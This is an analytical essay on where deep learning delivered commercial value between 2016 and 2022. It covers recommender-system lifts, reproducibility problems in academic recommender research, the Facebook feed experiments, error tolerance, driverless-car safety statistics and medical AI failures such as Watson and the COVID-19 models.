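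DLRM contains no transformer and uses only older techniques. The Google Play system dates from a year before the transformer. The most widespread commercial use of deep learning between 2017 and 2022 therefore owed much less to the period's famous research than one might expect from its timing.

### How much computing went to ranking

Gupta and colleagues reported in 2019 that recommendation used about 79% of the AI inference processing time in a Facebook data centre. Three types of ranking model alone accounted for 65%. All other AI inference, including image recognition and the translation of posts, used the remaining fifth.

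This is strong evidence that one of the largest users of AI concentrated it in one kind of work, but weaker evidence of how much that work was worth. A feed has to be ranked again every time somebody opens it, so ranking uses a lot of processing even if each ranking is worth a tiny fraction of a cent. Ranking is also slow for the amount of arithmetic it involves, because the processor spends much of its time fetching embeddings from memory. Looking up embeddings took about 0.25 arithmetic operations per byte of data, compared with 141 for a typical layer of an image network. The processing figure also leaves out training.

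Google used its computers more evenly. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, broke down the use of its TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks:

| Type of network | July 2016, inference | April 2019, training and inference | February 2020, inference | October 2022, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender models and other plain layered networks | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
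| Recurrent networks, which read text in sequence | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional networks, mostly for images | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformers | – | 21% | 28% | 57% |

The columns measure different things, so the top row can't be read as a steady decline. Two columns cover inference, one covers training, and one mixes them. They also come from different generations of chip. Only July 2016 and February 2020 are roughly comparable, and between them the share fell from 61% to 25%. Google did not necessarily do less ranking, since the total amount of computing may have grown several times over.

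The last column covers 30 days of training shortly before ChatGPT came out. Large language models already took 31% of the computing, and models of BERT's type another 26%. Google was therefore using more of this computing for language than for recommendation when the public could use few products built on large language models. If the narrow-use reading means that companies cared only about feeds and advertisements, it describes Facebook in 2019 better than Google in 2022. But some of Google's transformers served its search engine, where they too were a hidden improvement to an old product.

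### What deep networks added to simpler ranking

Companies measure the value of a new ranking system by giving it to one group of users and leaving a similar group with the old one. The lift is the percentage difference between the groups. Because users are assigned at random, this is much better evidence than a rise in sales after a launch.

In 2016, Google tested deep learning against an older method, logistic regression. For three weeks, 1% of Google Play users got recommendations from a highly tuned logistic regression, 1% from a neural network, and 1% from "Wide & Deep", which combined the two. All three models used the same inputs. The logistic part was good at memorizing particular pairs, such as that people who had installed Netflix often installed the music app Pandora. The neural part was better at making predictions about pairs that were rare or absent in its training data.

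| System | Accuracy on past records (AUC) | Change in app installs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.726 | – |
| Neural network alone | 0.722 | +2.9% |
| Wide & Deep | 0.728 | +3.9% |

AUC is the chance that the system scores an item the user chose above one the user ignored, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The neural network alone did slightly worse than logistic regression on past records but clearly better with real users. Cheng and colleagues suggested that this was because the records were fixed, while a live system could try new recommendations and learn from the response. If they were right, accuracy on past records could understate a new method's usefulness, and researchers without a live service had no way to notice.

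A lift of 3.9% is real but modest, and it came entirely from embedded use.

Alibaba reported larger gains a year later. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction*, pointed out that earlier networks summed up everything a shopper had looked at in one fixed list of numbers, whatever the advertisement. They gave the example of a young mother who had recently looked at coats, earrings, handbags and children's clothes. When the system considers showing her a new handbag, the old handbags should count for more than the coats. Their network gives each past product its own weight:

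interest in advertisement A = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₙeₙ

Each e is the embedding of a product she has looked at, and the matching a measures how relevant that product is to the advertisement. This is a form of attention, which Zhou and colleagues adapted from machine translation. In this case an advance in language research quickly found a commercial use in advertising products such as handbags.

In a live test in May and June 2017, the new network raised clicks by up to 10.0% and revenue per view by up to 3.8%. But the system it replaced was already a deep network, so the test did not measure how much deep learning had added to simpler methods. Zhou and colleagues compared their network with logistic regression only on past records, where logistic regression had an AUC of 0.574, the older deep network 0.597 and the new one 0.608. The gain in AUC from logistic regression to the older deep network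 was about twice the gain from the older network to the new one. Moving from logistic regression to the older network probably raised clicks as well, but Google's experience shows that the size of the increase can't be inferred from AUC.

Clicks and revenue also rose by different amounts, 10% and 3.8%. If both figures describe the same test, the average click brought in about 6% less money than before (1.038/1.10 ≈ 0.94). Alibaba deliberately gave the chance of a click more weight than the price when it ranked advertisements. A reported gain in clicks can therefore be more than twice the gain in revenue.

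Most published tests from the years that followed compared one deep network with another. Examples are the tests in *Deep Interest Evolution Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2018), on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao; *Multi-Interactive Attention Network for Fine-grained Feature Learning in CTR Prediction* (2020), on the payment service Alipay; *Deep Intention-Aware Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2022), on a section of the Taobao app; and *Deep Evolutional Instant Interest Network for CTR Prediction in Trigger-Induced Recommendation* (2024), on Alibaba.com.

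| Where and when | Lift |
|---|---|
| Taobao advertisements, June–July 2018 | +20.7% click rate, +17.1% revenue per thousand views |
| Alipay offers, ten days, published 2020 | +0.41% click rate |
| Section of the Taobao app, September–October 2022 | Up to +4.74% click rate |
| Five parts of Alibaba.com, published 2024 | +0.56% to +1.53% conversion rate |

These figures are probably higher than the typical result, because companies have little reason to publish a model that failed. They also cannot be multiplied together, because the tests had different starting points and covered different parts of different services.

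A recommender model that raises the click rate in one setting can do worse than another system elsewhere, so a company that relies on one published result could install a model that makes its own service worse. The Deep Intention-Aware Network raised the click rate by up to 4.74% in one section of Taobao. Alibaba.com never tested it on users, because it was only slightly better than another model on past records and putting a new model into service takes a lot of work. *Collaborative Contrastive Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2024) then tested it on Taobao during the Double 11 shopping festival, where its click rate was 5.6% lower than the comparison system's.

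### Why simple methods still won in many papers

Academic research gives a much less favourable picture of the same technology. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven. Simple methods often beat six of those seven.

In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) extended the study to 26 papers from 2015 to 2018 and could reproduce 12 of them. They tested each neural method on the data its inventors had used and compared it with older methods that they tuned carefully. Simple techniques, such as recommending what users with similar tastes had liked, beat eight of the 12. Older methods that learn from data but use no deep network beat three more. Only one neural method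 clearly beat all the older ones, and only on one dataset.

The older methods often took far less computing time as well. One neural method took almost five days to train on a set of film ratings, while an older method that did better on every measure took four minutes. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everybody worked better than any personalized method.

The reasons resemble those behind the vanishing gains in metric learning. Researchers tuned their own method but copied the settings for competing methods from other papers. In several cases they also used the test data to decide when to stop training. Neural Collaborative Filtering, a weak method, then became the standard baseline, so later papers could report progress just by beating it.

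These findings are consistent with the live tests because the two kinds of evidence concern different problems. Most of the reproduced methods used little more than a table of which users had chosen which items, while Google and Alibaba also had the time of day, the device, the page and long histories for each user. The companies also had far more data. One of the larger public datasets held 20 million film ratings, while Google Play had over 500 billion examples. A network with hundreds of millions of weights can learn much more from the companies' larger and more detailed data.

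The amount of data cannot fully explain the advantage of deep networks over logistic regression. Zhou and colleagues tested logistic regression and an ordinary deep network on three datasets and measured how far each scored above guessing. By that measure, logistic regression was about 24% worse on Alibaba's own records, but only 1.6% worse on 20 million film ratings. It was also about 24% worse on Amazon product reviews, although that dataset had fewer than 2 million examples. Zhou and colleagues thought their own design did so well on the Amazon data because the data included rich histories of what each user had done.

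Companies also tested against stronger baselines. Google's engineers compared the new system, on real users, with one that the business depended on and that colleagues had tuned for years. Academic papers usually had neither such a baseline nor live users. But nobody outside Google or Alibaba can repeat the live tests, whereas Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues published all their code. Their studies left out research that relied only on companies' private data, so they could not have confirmed or refuted the industrial results.

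Deep learning therefore seems to have improved ranking by a few per cent where data was plentiful and varied, and often not at all elsewhere. Many papers claimed better recommenders between 2015 and 2018, but most of the gains they reported were not real.

### What ranking added to an unranked feed

Estimates of the value of recommendation as a whole are much larger. Gupta and colleagues cite estimates that it accounted for up to 35% of Amazon's revenue, 75% of the films people watched on Netflix and 60% of the videos they watched on YouTube. These are shares of what people bought or watched after a recommendation, and many people would have found the same thing, or something as good, without one. The only way to find out how many is to remove the ranking and see what people choose.

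Kantrowitz (2021), in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, reported from leaked documents that in February 2018 a Facebook researcher switched off almost all News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users, or roughly a million people. Engagement fell significantly. People hid 50% more posts and saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow. Yet Facebook made more money, because people scrolled longer to find something interesting and saw more advertisements.

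Ranking may still have made money for Facebook overall. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* notes that people who find a feed annoying may eventually leave, which would lose the company far more money than the extra advertisements bring in. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes leaked slides from May 2018 in which a Facebook employee called the evidence in favour of ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", and wrote that use and engagement dropped at once wherever the company turned it off. The same employee thought ranking had a drawback that such tests did not measure. People could add friends they hardly cared about, because the system would hide most of those friends' posts, and this discouraged everyone from sharing anything personal.

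The best evidence of ranking's effect comes from a three-month experiment during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to a feed with the newest posts first, and left others with the usual ranking. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that people with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, and people with the newest-first feed spent 37% more. Both groups were unusually heavy users, so they are better compared with each other than with the average user. Since 1.37/1.73 is about 0.79, removing ranking cut the time people spent by about 21%.

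This looks inconsistent with the 2018 test, in which people scrolled for longer. The two feeds were different, though, since a feed with ranking mostly switched off is not necessarily chronological. Users may also search harder at first and give up later, but neither study shows this. The 2020 result deserves more weight because outside researchers designed the experiment and published it in *Science*, and it lasted three months, which is long enough for some habits to change.

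If advertising revenue had fallen in proportion to time spent, ranking would have been worth about $18 billion in 2020, roughly a fifth of Facebook's $86 billion revenue. This estimate is rough because the 2018 test shows that time, engagement and revenue can move in different directions. It also overstates deep learning's contribution, since Facebook ranked its feed long before it used deep networks, and a simpler ranker would have kept some of those users scrolling.

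Ranking was good at keeping people on the platform, but none of these experiments settles whether it made them better off. On Facebook, the newest-first feed had 43% fewer posts with uncivil content than the ranked feed but 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, and it made no significant difference to people's political attitudes.

### Why the gains stayed with large companies

The Alipay paper remarks that on a large commercial platform even a 0.1% increase in the click rate can bring huge benefits. The reason is simple multiplication:

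yearly gain = lift × revenue affected

A 1% increase in sales is worth $1 billion a year to a company with $100 billion in sales, and $100,000 to one with $10 million. The larger company can pay for a whole research department with that money, while the smaller one could not pay even one experienced American engineer, and would also need data systems and computers. Facebook had $55.8 billion of revenue in 2018, almost all from advertising, so a 0.1% increase was worth about $56 million.

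Turned round, the formula gives the smallest company for which a system pays:

break-even revenue = yearly cost / lift

If a small team and its computers cost $1 million a year, a 1% lift covers that cost when annual revenue is above $100 million. Google Play's 3.9% lift would do so above about $26 million, and a 50% lift above $2 million. These thresholds are too low, because they count all extra revenue as profit and apply a lift on one page to the whole business.

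Small companies also found it hard to tell whether a new system worked. By a common rule of thumb, a test needs about 16 × p × (1 − p)/d² views in each group, where p is the normal click rate and d is the difference the test should detect. To detect a 1% lift on a click rate of 5%, d is 0.0005, and each group needs about 3 million views. A shop with a million views a month would need six months to fill both groups, while Facebook could do it within minutes.

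The same arithmetic bears on whether AI was weak or only narrow in its use. A technology that raised sales by half would have spread to small shops very quickly, even at a high price. Ranking stayed with large companies partly because each improvement was small. Its concentration there is therefore some evidence against the idea that firms had an enormously useful technology and neglected to apply it elsewhere. But ranking is only one use, and older methods were already good at it, so we can't conclude that deep learning would have added only a few per cent to work that no software had done before.

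Small companies got some of the benefit without building their own AI systems. A bakery that advertised on Facebook used Facebook's ranking network to find customers, and from 2019 Amazon rented out recommendation software to other businesses. A count of firms that had built such systems would not include the bakery.

### TikTok, and what Meta gained later

A lift measures an improvement to an existing product, so it is a poor measure of ranking's value to a product that could not exist without it. TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, was the closest example in this period. Its main feed consists largely of videos from people the user does not follow, so without ranking there would be no obvious order to show them in. ByteDance merged TikTok with a rival app, Musical.ly, in August 2018, and by September 2021 TikTok had a billion monthly users.

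TikTok is the best counterexample to the claim that AI in these years only improved existing products, but it is much less clear how much of its growth came from better AI. TikTok inherited Musical.ly's users, spent heavily on advertising, made videos easy to produce, and grew fastest when the pandemic kept people at home. In 2022 ByteDance's engineers described a system that kept learning from new clicks during the day. In one test, shortening the time between updates from five hours to half an hour improved its predictions only slightly. Short videos may have helped more than any particular neural network, since someone who watches a hundred clips in an evening gives the system a hundred reactions to learn from, compared with one for a film.

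Ranking kept improving after 2022. Meta, Facebook's parent company, told investors in July 2025 that better recommendations had raised the time people spent on Facebook by 5% and on Instagram by 6% in one quarter. It also said that a new model for choosing advertisements had raised conversions, such as purchases, by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. Meta trained that model at a scale more typical of large language models. In January 2026 it reported a 3.5% rise in clicks on Facebook advertisements after doubling the number of chips used for training and changing the model's design.

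These are Meta's own figures for its successes, and it gave few details of the tests. But the gains are about the same size as Google Play's 3.9% in 2016, even though Meta's system had already been tuned for almost another decade. They were also worth much more money. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so a 1% gain across the business would have brought in about $2 billion that year, compared with about $400 million in 2017.

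## Which uses could bear errors, and which could not

A recommender system can be wrong most of the time and still make money. A shopper who ignores nine suggested handbags and buys the tenth has lost a few seconds. A mistake by a driverless car can kill someone. Whether a system was accurate enough to use therefore depended on the job.

### How many errors a use can bear

A system is worth using when

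B > p × c + k

Here B is the benefit of using it once, compared with doing without it, p is the chance of a harmful error, c is the average cost of such an error, and k is the cost of checking the result. Rearranging the formula gives the highest error rate at which the system still pays, which is the error tolerance of that use:

error tolerance = (B − k) / c

Suppose a reader would pay 50 cents to read a web page in a language she does not know, and a bad mistranslation would waste a dollar's worth of her time. If she doesn't check the translations, she breaks even when half of them are bad, so the error tolerance is 50%. A company that uses the same software on a contract saves $200 on a translator, but a mistake might cost it $50,000, so the error tolerance is 0.4%. Paying someone $150 to check the translation would catch many of the mistakes but use up most of the saving. These amounts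 are invented, but they show how software that is good enough for one use can make mistakes more than a hundred times too often for another.

Some of the figures for cars come from real data. The quarterly totals in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, add up to about 3,294 billion miles of driving in 2024. *Quick Facts 2024*, a summary of US road accidents, counts 36,297 fatal crashes that year, or one for every 91 million miles. A person driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take about 345 years to cover that distance.

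Suppose a driverless car frees 50 cents' worth of the driver's time per mile, which is $15 an hour at 30 miles an hour. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at a little over $13 million, and some crashes kill more than one person, so a fatal crash costs about $14 million. The error tolerance is therefore 0.50/14,000,000, or one fatal crash every 28 million miles. Human drivers also crash, so only crashes beyond the human rate should count against the software. The car could then have a fatal crash every 21 million miles, over four times as often as a human driver, and still be worth using.

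That figure is too generous because it leaves out injuries, which are about sixty times as common as deaths, and the damage a death would do to the company. If one fatal crash could destroy a business worth $1 billion, the error tolerance falls to one in 2 billion miles, about 22 times better than human drivers manage. Checking with a safety driver does not help either, because someone who watches the road costs as much as an ordinary driver, so k cancels B.

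### Uses that could bear errors

Translation was one of the clearest successes. Google's older software translated a sentence phrase by phrase, while its neural network processed the whole sentence before translating it. In September 2016, Le and Schuster announced in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* that the network was doing all of Google Translate's Chinese-to-English work on phones and the web, about 18 million translations a day. They reported that it cut errors by 55% to 85% on several major language pairs.

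Google did not count errors one by one, however. For the accompanying paper, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), people fluent in both languages scored 500 sentences per language pair from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). From Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.694, the network 4.263 and human translators 4.636. Google divided the improvement by the old system's distance from the human score:

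(4.263 − 3.694) / (4.636 − 3.694) = 0.60

By Google's method, the network had closed 60% of the gap to human translators. Measured against a perfect score of 6, it had closed only about 25% of the gap. Across the six language pairs, Google's method gives 58% to 87% and the second gives 25% to 49%. Google's method overstates the network's progress, but the second probably understates it, since even the human translations averaged only about 5.

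The benchmark score understated the gain in translation quality. On a public English-to-French test, a group of eight networks scored only 40.35 BLEU points to the older method's 37.0, yet in human ratings it closed 62% of the gap between the older method and human translators. Further training added 0.8 BLEU points but did not improve the human ratings.

The launch came shortly before the transformer, but translation kept improving. In June 2020 Google reported an average rise of 5 BLEU points across more than 100 languages in about a year, and compared this to the gain from switching to neural networks. Errors remained common. In 2016 Le and Schuster acknowledged that the network dropped words, mistranslated names and ignored context from the rest of the page. A tourist reading a menu could tolerate such errors.

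Search engines can also bear many errors, because a user who sees one bad result can click on the next. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* announced in October 2019 that BERT would help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States. For example, the old system had answered "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa" with pages for Americans going to Brazil, because it gave too little weight to the word "to". BERT still failed on "what state is south of Nebraska", returning a community called South Nebraska. Google called the change its biggest improvement in five years but gave no figure for how much the results improved. A year later it said that it used BERT in almost every English search, but that doesn't show how often BERT changed the answer.

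Companies did publish figures on how much speech recognition improved. In 2012, a deep network got 12.3% of words wrong on Google's voice input, compared with 16.0% for the older statistical method, which was trained on more data. In 2017, Google's researchers reduced errors on a set of voice searches from 6.7% to 5.6% by replacing several components with a single network. Someone setting a kitchen timer can repeat the request if it fails. But averages hid large differences between speakers. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found that they got about 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans.

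If face unlocking fails to recognise a phone's owner, the owner types a passcode, but if it accepts a thief, the owner may lose a great deal. Designers can therefore make the software strict, even though it will then reject the owner more often. Apple said in 2017 that a random stranger had a one in a million chance of unlocking a phone with Face ID, compared with one in 50,000 for its fingerprint reader.

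Fraud detection is a less obvious example of a use that could bear errors, because each error costs money. Suppose a shop sells an item for $100 that cost it $90. Blocking a fraudulent order saves $90, and blocking an honest one loses $10 of profit. The shop should therefore block any order with more than a 10% chance of fraud. If it blocks orders with exactly a 10% chance, nine in ten of those customers are honest, and it still breaks even. In 2019 Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, credited machine learning with about $1 billion of extra revenue for the businesses that used Stripe. The revenue came from adjusting payment requests so that banks would accept more of them. Stripe's own profit from this was much smaller.

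### What deep learning added to older methods

In April 2022, Gwern explained where deep learning's value had gone by listing its uses in an ordinary smartphone. Deep learning unlocked the phone, improved photographs, transcribed calls, translated pages, filtered spam, predicted traffic and chose advertisements. It also helped to cool the data centres behind these services. He thought people did not notice because upgrades to existing products are easy to miss.

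A critic thought this conclusion was probably right but that many of the examples were exaggerated. Face recognition, transcription, translation and synthetic speech seemed to be genuine examples. But spam filters had worked fairly well before deep learning, the main techniques in phone cameras did not depend on it, and recommender systems used it only in part. The critic had also heard from developers at Google that an effort to design apps around AI had gone badly because the software was too unreliable to use except where failure did not matter or where they had a fallback. That account is hearsay, but there was a public failure in 2015, when Google Photos labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, which harmed Google far more than an ordinary labelling error would.

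Their dispute turns on counterfactual value, which is the value of a product with deep learning minus its value with the best method the company would otherwise have used. If a new filter blocks 99.9% of spam and the old one would have blocked 99.8%, the new filter does nearly all the blocking but has little counterfactual value. Companies' own figures make it possible to judge several of the examples:

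| Use | Compared with | Reported difference | Counterfactual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 2016 | Google's phrase-based system | Closed 58–87% of the gap to human translators | Large |
| Voice input, 2012 | Older statistical method | Word errors down from 16.0% to 12.3% | Large |
| Google Maps arrival times, 2020 | Google's previous system | Up to half of the bad estimates removed | Small per trip |
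| Gmail spam, 2019 | Gmail's existing filters | 100 million more messages blocked a day | Small per message |
| Data-centre cooling, 2016 | Google's existing controls | Up to 40% less energy used for cooling | Large, but simpler methods might have done as well |
| Search, 2019 | Google's previous ranking | One in ten US English searches affected | Unknown |
| Phone cameras | Combining several exposures | None published | Probably small in low light |

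Both sides could be right about arrival times in Google Maps. Google said in 2020 that its estimates had already been accurate for over 97% of trips, and that a neural network from DeepMind had cut the remaining inaccuracies by up to 50% in some cities. That would improve at most about 1.5% of trips. On these figures, the critic was right to doubt that deep learning accounted for most of the accuracy of traffic forecasts. But Google Maps had over a billion users, so even 1.5% of trips is a very large number.

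The extra 100 million spam messages blocked each day were a small gain. Gmail's filters were already blocking more than 99.9% of spam, and Google later said it stopped nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, so the extra 100 million would be under 1% of that. The gain from suggested text in email looks even smaller. Google said in 2018 that its Smart Compose feature saved people from typing a billion characters a week. Gmail had about 1.5 billion users then, so that is less than one character per user a week, although many of them did not yet have the feature.

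The critic had a good case on cameras. Google's Night Sight, introduced in 2018, combined up to 15 exposures to make a bright picture in the dark. Averaging n exposures reduces random noise by a factor of √n, so 15 exposures cut it nearly fourfold. The mathematics is centuries old. Neural networks mattered more for portraits, where the phone has to tell the person from the background before it blurs the background.

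For years, Stripe detected fraud by combining a neural network with decision trees, an older method that sorts payments through a series of yes-or-no questions. When its engineers first tried to drop the trees, the system caught about 1.5% less fraud, and they did not switch to a neural network alone until 2022. Collison's $1 billion is therefore evidence about machine learning in general, and only weak evidence about deep learning.

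The published figures support both Gwern's claim that deep learning was widely used and the critic's claim that it often added a few per cent or less. Translation and speech were exceptions because the older methods were poor, whereas spam filters and arrival-time estimates were already good. Recommender systems had similarly small gains, which made large sums only because the companies were so big.

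None of these comparisons measures the value of a product that older methods could not have supported. Deep learning was adding such features, like searching an unsorted photo library for "passport", but most appeared inside existing apps. Someone hoping for an entirely new type of product would have been disappointed even if every item on Gwern's list had been correct.

### How many people knew they were using AI

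A later survey supports Gwern's claim that AI went unnoticed. Maese, in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, describes a Gallup poll of nearly 4,000 American adults between 26 November and 4 December 2024. When asked whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% were unsure. The pollsters then asked about six common kinds of AI-enabled product (voice assistants, navigation, weather forecasts, social media, streaming and online shopping), and found that 99% had used at least one in the past week and 83% had used at least four.

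Half of those who had said no used five or six of the products, and 35% of them had used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, which could hardly work without speech recognition. The other products depended less clearly on AI. A weather app counted as AI even if most of its forecast came from physical simulations, and a shopping site counted even if its recommendations contributed little. The survey shows that people were poor at recognising AI in everyday products, but it did not measure how much worse the products would have been without AI. The survey also took place two years after ChatGPT's release, when people had heard far more about AI than in 2022.

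### Driverless cars

By 2020, the uses that had failed were getting more attention than the ones that worked. The Economist devoted seven articles to the limits of AI that June. As Wladawsky-Berger summarises them, billions of people used machine learning every day, mostly without noticing, yet it "has failed to deliver on some of its proponents' more grandiose promises". Driverless cars and medical diagnosis were the main examples. The magazine expected an "AI autumn" of lower enthusiasm, but not a collapse in funding like those of the 1970s and 1980s. The issue came out about two weeks after the GPT-3 paper, so it is better evidence of opinion at the time than of where the technology was heading.

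Companies had made specific promises about driverless cars. In August 2016 Ford said it would have a car with no steering wheel in a commercial ride service by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, opened a ride service without safety drivers to the public in October 2020, in about 50 square miles of suburban Phoenix. Cruise, owned by General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in part of San Francisco in June 2022. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, that October.

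Some systems clearly failed because they were not capable enough. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber stopped testing for months and gave up its driverless car division in 2020.

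Even the best self-driving cars still needed help fairly often. In 2021 Waymo's test drivers in California took over 292 times in about 2.3 million miles, or once every 8,000 miles. This rate can't be compared directly with one fatal crash per 91 million miles, because most of those incidents would not have led to a crash and companies had some discretion over what to report. But it suggests that the cars were not ready to drive on every road and in all weather without human help.

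A company with a safe enough car would still have struggled to prove it. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as people. If F is the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a car with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of such a record:

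n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

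Injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes less driving to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet with no injuries could show that it matched the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles after about 4 million miles. By January 2023 Waymo had driven a million miles with nobody at the wheel and had reported no injuries. But by the same formula, a perfect record over a million miles rules out only rates above about 300 injuries per 100 million miles, so Waymo could not yet have shown that its cars were as safe as human drivers, even if they were.

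Later results were much more favourable. A 2025 study by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The company had an interest in the result, and the distance was only a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock thought necessary to assess the death rate. But serious injuries are common enough that a difference of this size is hard to dismiss.

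Services then spread quickly. In March 2024 Marcus wrote that over $100 billion of investment had produced "no commercial rollout", which was already an overstatement, since Waymo was selling rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities with service in September 2026, while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas. On 14 October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car. Two weeks later, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company was adding about five times the area of its original Phoenix service in one week.

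The forecasts for 2020 were therefore wrong by at least five years. Meanwhile, the human safety record that self-driving cars had to match became slightly worse, going from 1.19 US road deaths per 100 million miles in 2016 to 1.34 in 2022, according to NHTSA.

### Radiology

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that within five years deep learning would read scans better than radiologists could, though he said it might take ten. Marcus pointed out in 2022 and again in 2024 that software had not replaced a single radiologist.

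Early research had seemed to support Hinton. In 2017 a Stanford team announced that its network, CheXNet, detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. But such programs often did worse at a different hospital. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems, one where 34% of the images showed pneumonia and one where about 1% did. The network could identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly, and that alone was a good guide to the diagnosis. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third.

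Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In one study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Software that read every scan perfectly would have left them with about two-thirds of their work. The number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025, to more than 400. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

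Software from the period was useful in a more modest role. Between April 2021 and July 2022, a Swedish trial assigned about 80,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In normal screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the other version, software sorted the scans by risk, and two radiologists read only the riskiest while one read the rest. The radiologists who used the software found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings. The software's errors were tolerable because a radiologist still looked at every scan, and k was low because hospitals already paid for that reading.

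### Watson for Oncology and the COVID-19 models

Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals to advise on cancer treatment, is a poor test of the period's research. IBM named it after the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and it relied heavily on guidance from doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. According to internal documents that the medical news site STAT obtained in 2018, it was trained largely on invented patients, with the number of cases ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. The documents described unsafe recommendations, such as giving a drug that can cause severe bleeding to a test patient who was already bleeding.

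Hospitals also disagreed about how good its advice was. In a study of 638 breast cancer patients in Bangalore, it matched the local specialists' choice 93% of the time, but a Danish hospital found agreement in only about a third of cases and did not buy it. Agreement is a weak measure because a program that only repeats what doctors would have done does not improve their decisions. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business. Watson failed because it was weak and had little good data, but we can learn almost nothing from its failure about transformers or large neural networks.

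COVID-19 gave researchers an urgent reason to apply newer methods. Laure Wynants and colleagues kept a running review of models that diagnosed the disease or predicted how ill a patient would become. By early 2021 they had assessed 232 models and thought only two were promising enough to test further. Many of the 232 used simple statistics, so the findings are not only about deep learning.

Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed research on machine learning for chest X-rays and CT scans. They started with 2,212 papers from 2020, found 62 good enough to examine in detail, and judged none of their models fit for use in hospitals. Some researchers had used X-rays of children under six as their examples of patients without COVID-19, so a program could score well by telling children from adults. Others had combined public collections that shared some images, and might have tested a program on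 images used to train it.

The same faults inflated scores elsewhere in machine learning. Here they also meant that a hospital willing to accept many mistakes still could not have decided whether the software was worth using, because the rule for error tolerance requires an estimate of p and a flawed test does not provide one.

### Weak systems or a high bar

One way to tell whether a system was weak or only held to a high standard is to ask whether people would have used it if its errors had done little harm. Watson for Oncology and most of the COVID-19 models fail this test, because doctors had no good reason to think the advice was better than their own judgment. The breast-screening software passes, since hospitals could use it once they found a role in which a radiologist would catch its mistakes. Waymo's 2022 cars also pass, because a car that could drive thousands of miles between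 interventions would have been extremely valuable if a crash had done no more harm than a bad search result.

One participant in the debate of April 2022 argued that modern societies demand too much safety, and that the society of 1900 would have welcomed the driverless cars of 2016 because horses were so dirty and dangerous. The calculation for the car gives this some support, because a purely economic rule would accept a car more dangerous than a human driver. But an attentive human driver would probably have stopped for Elaine Herzberg, so it was not unreasonable to expect the car that killed her to stop too.

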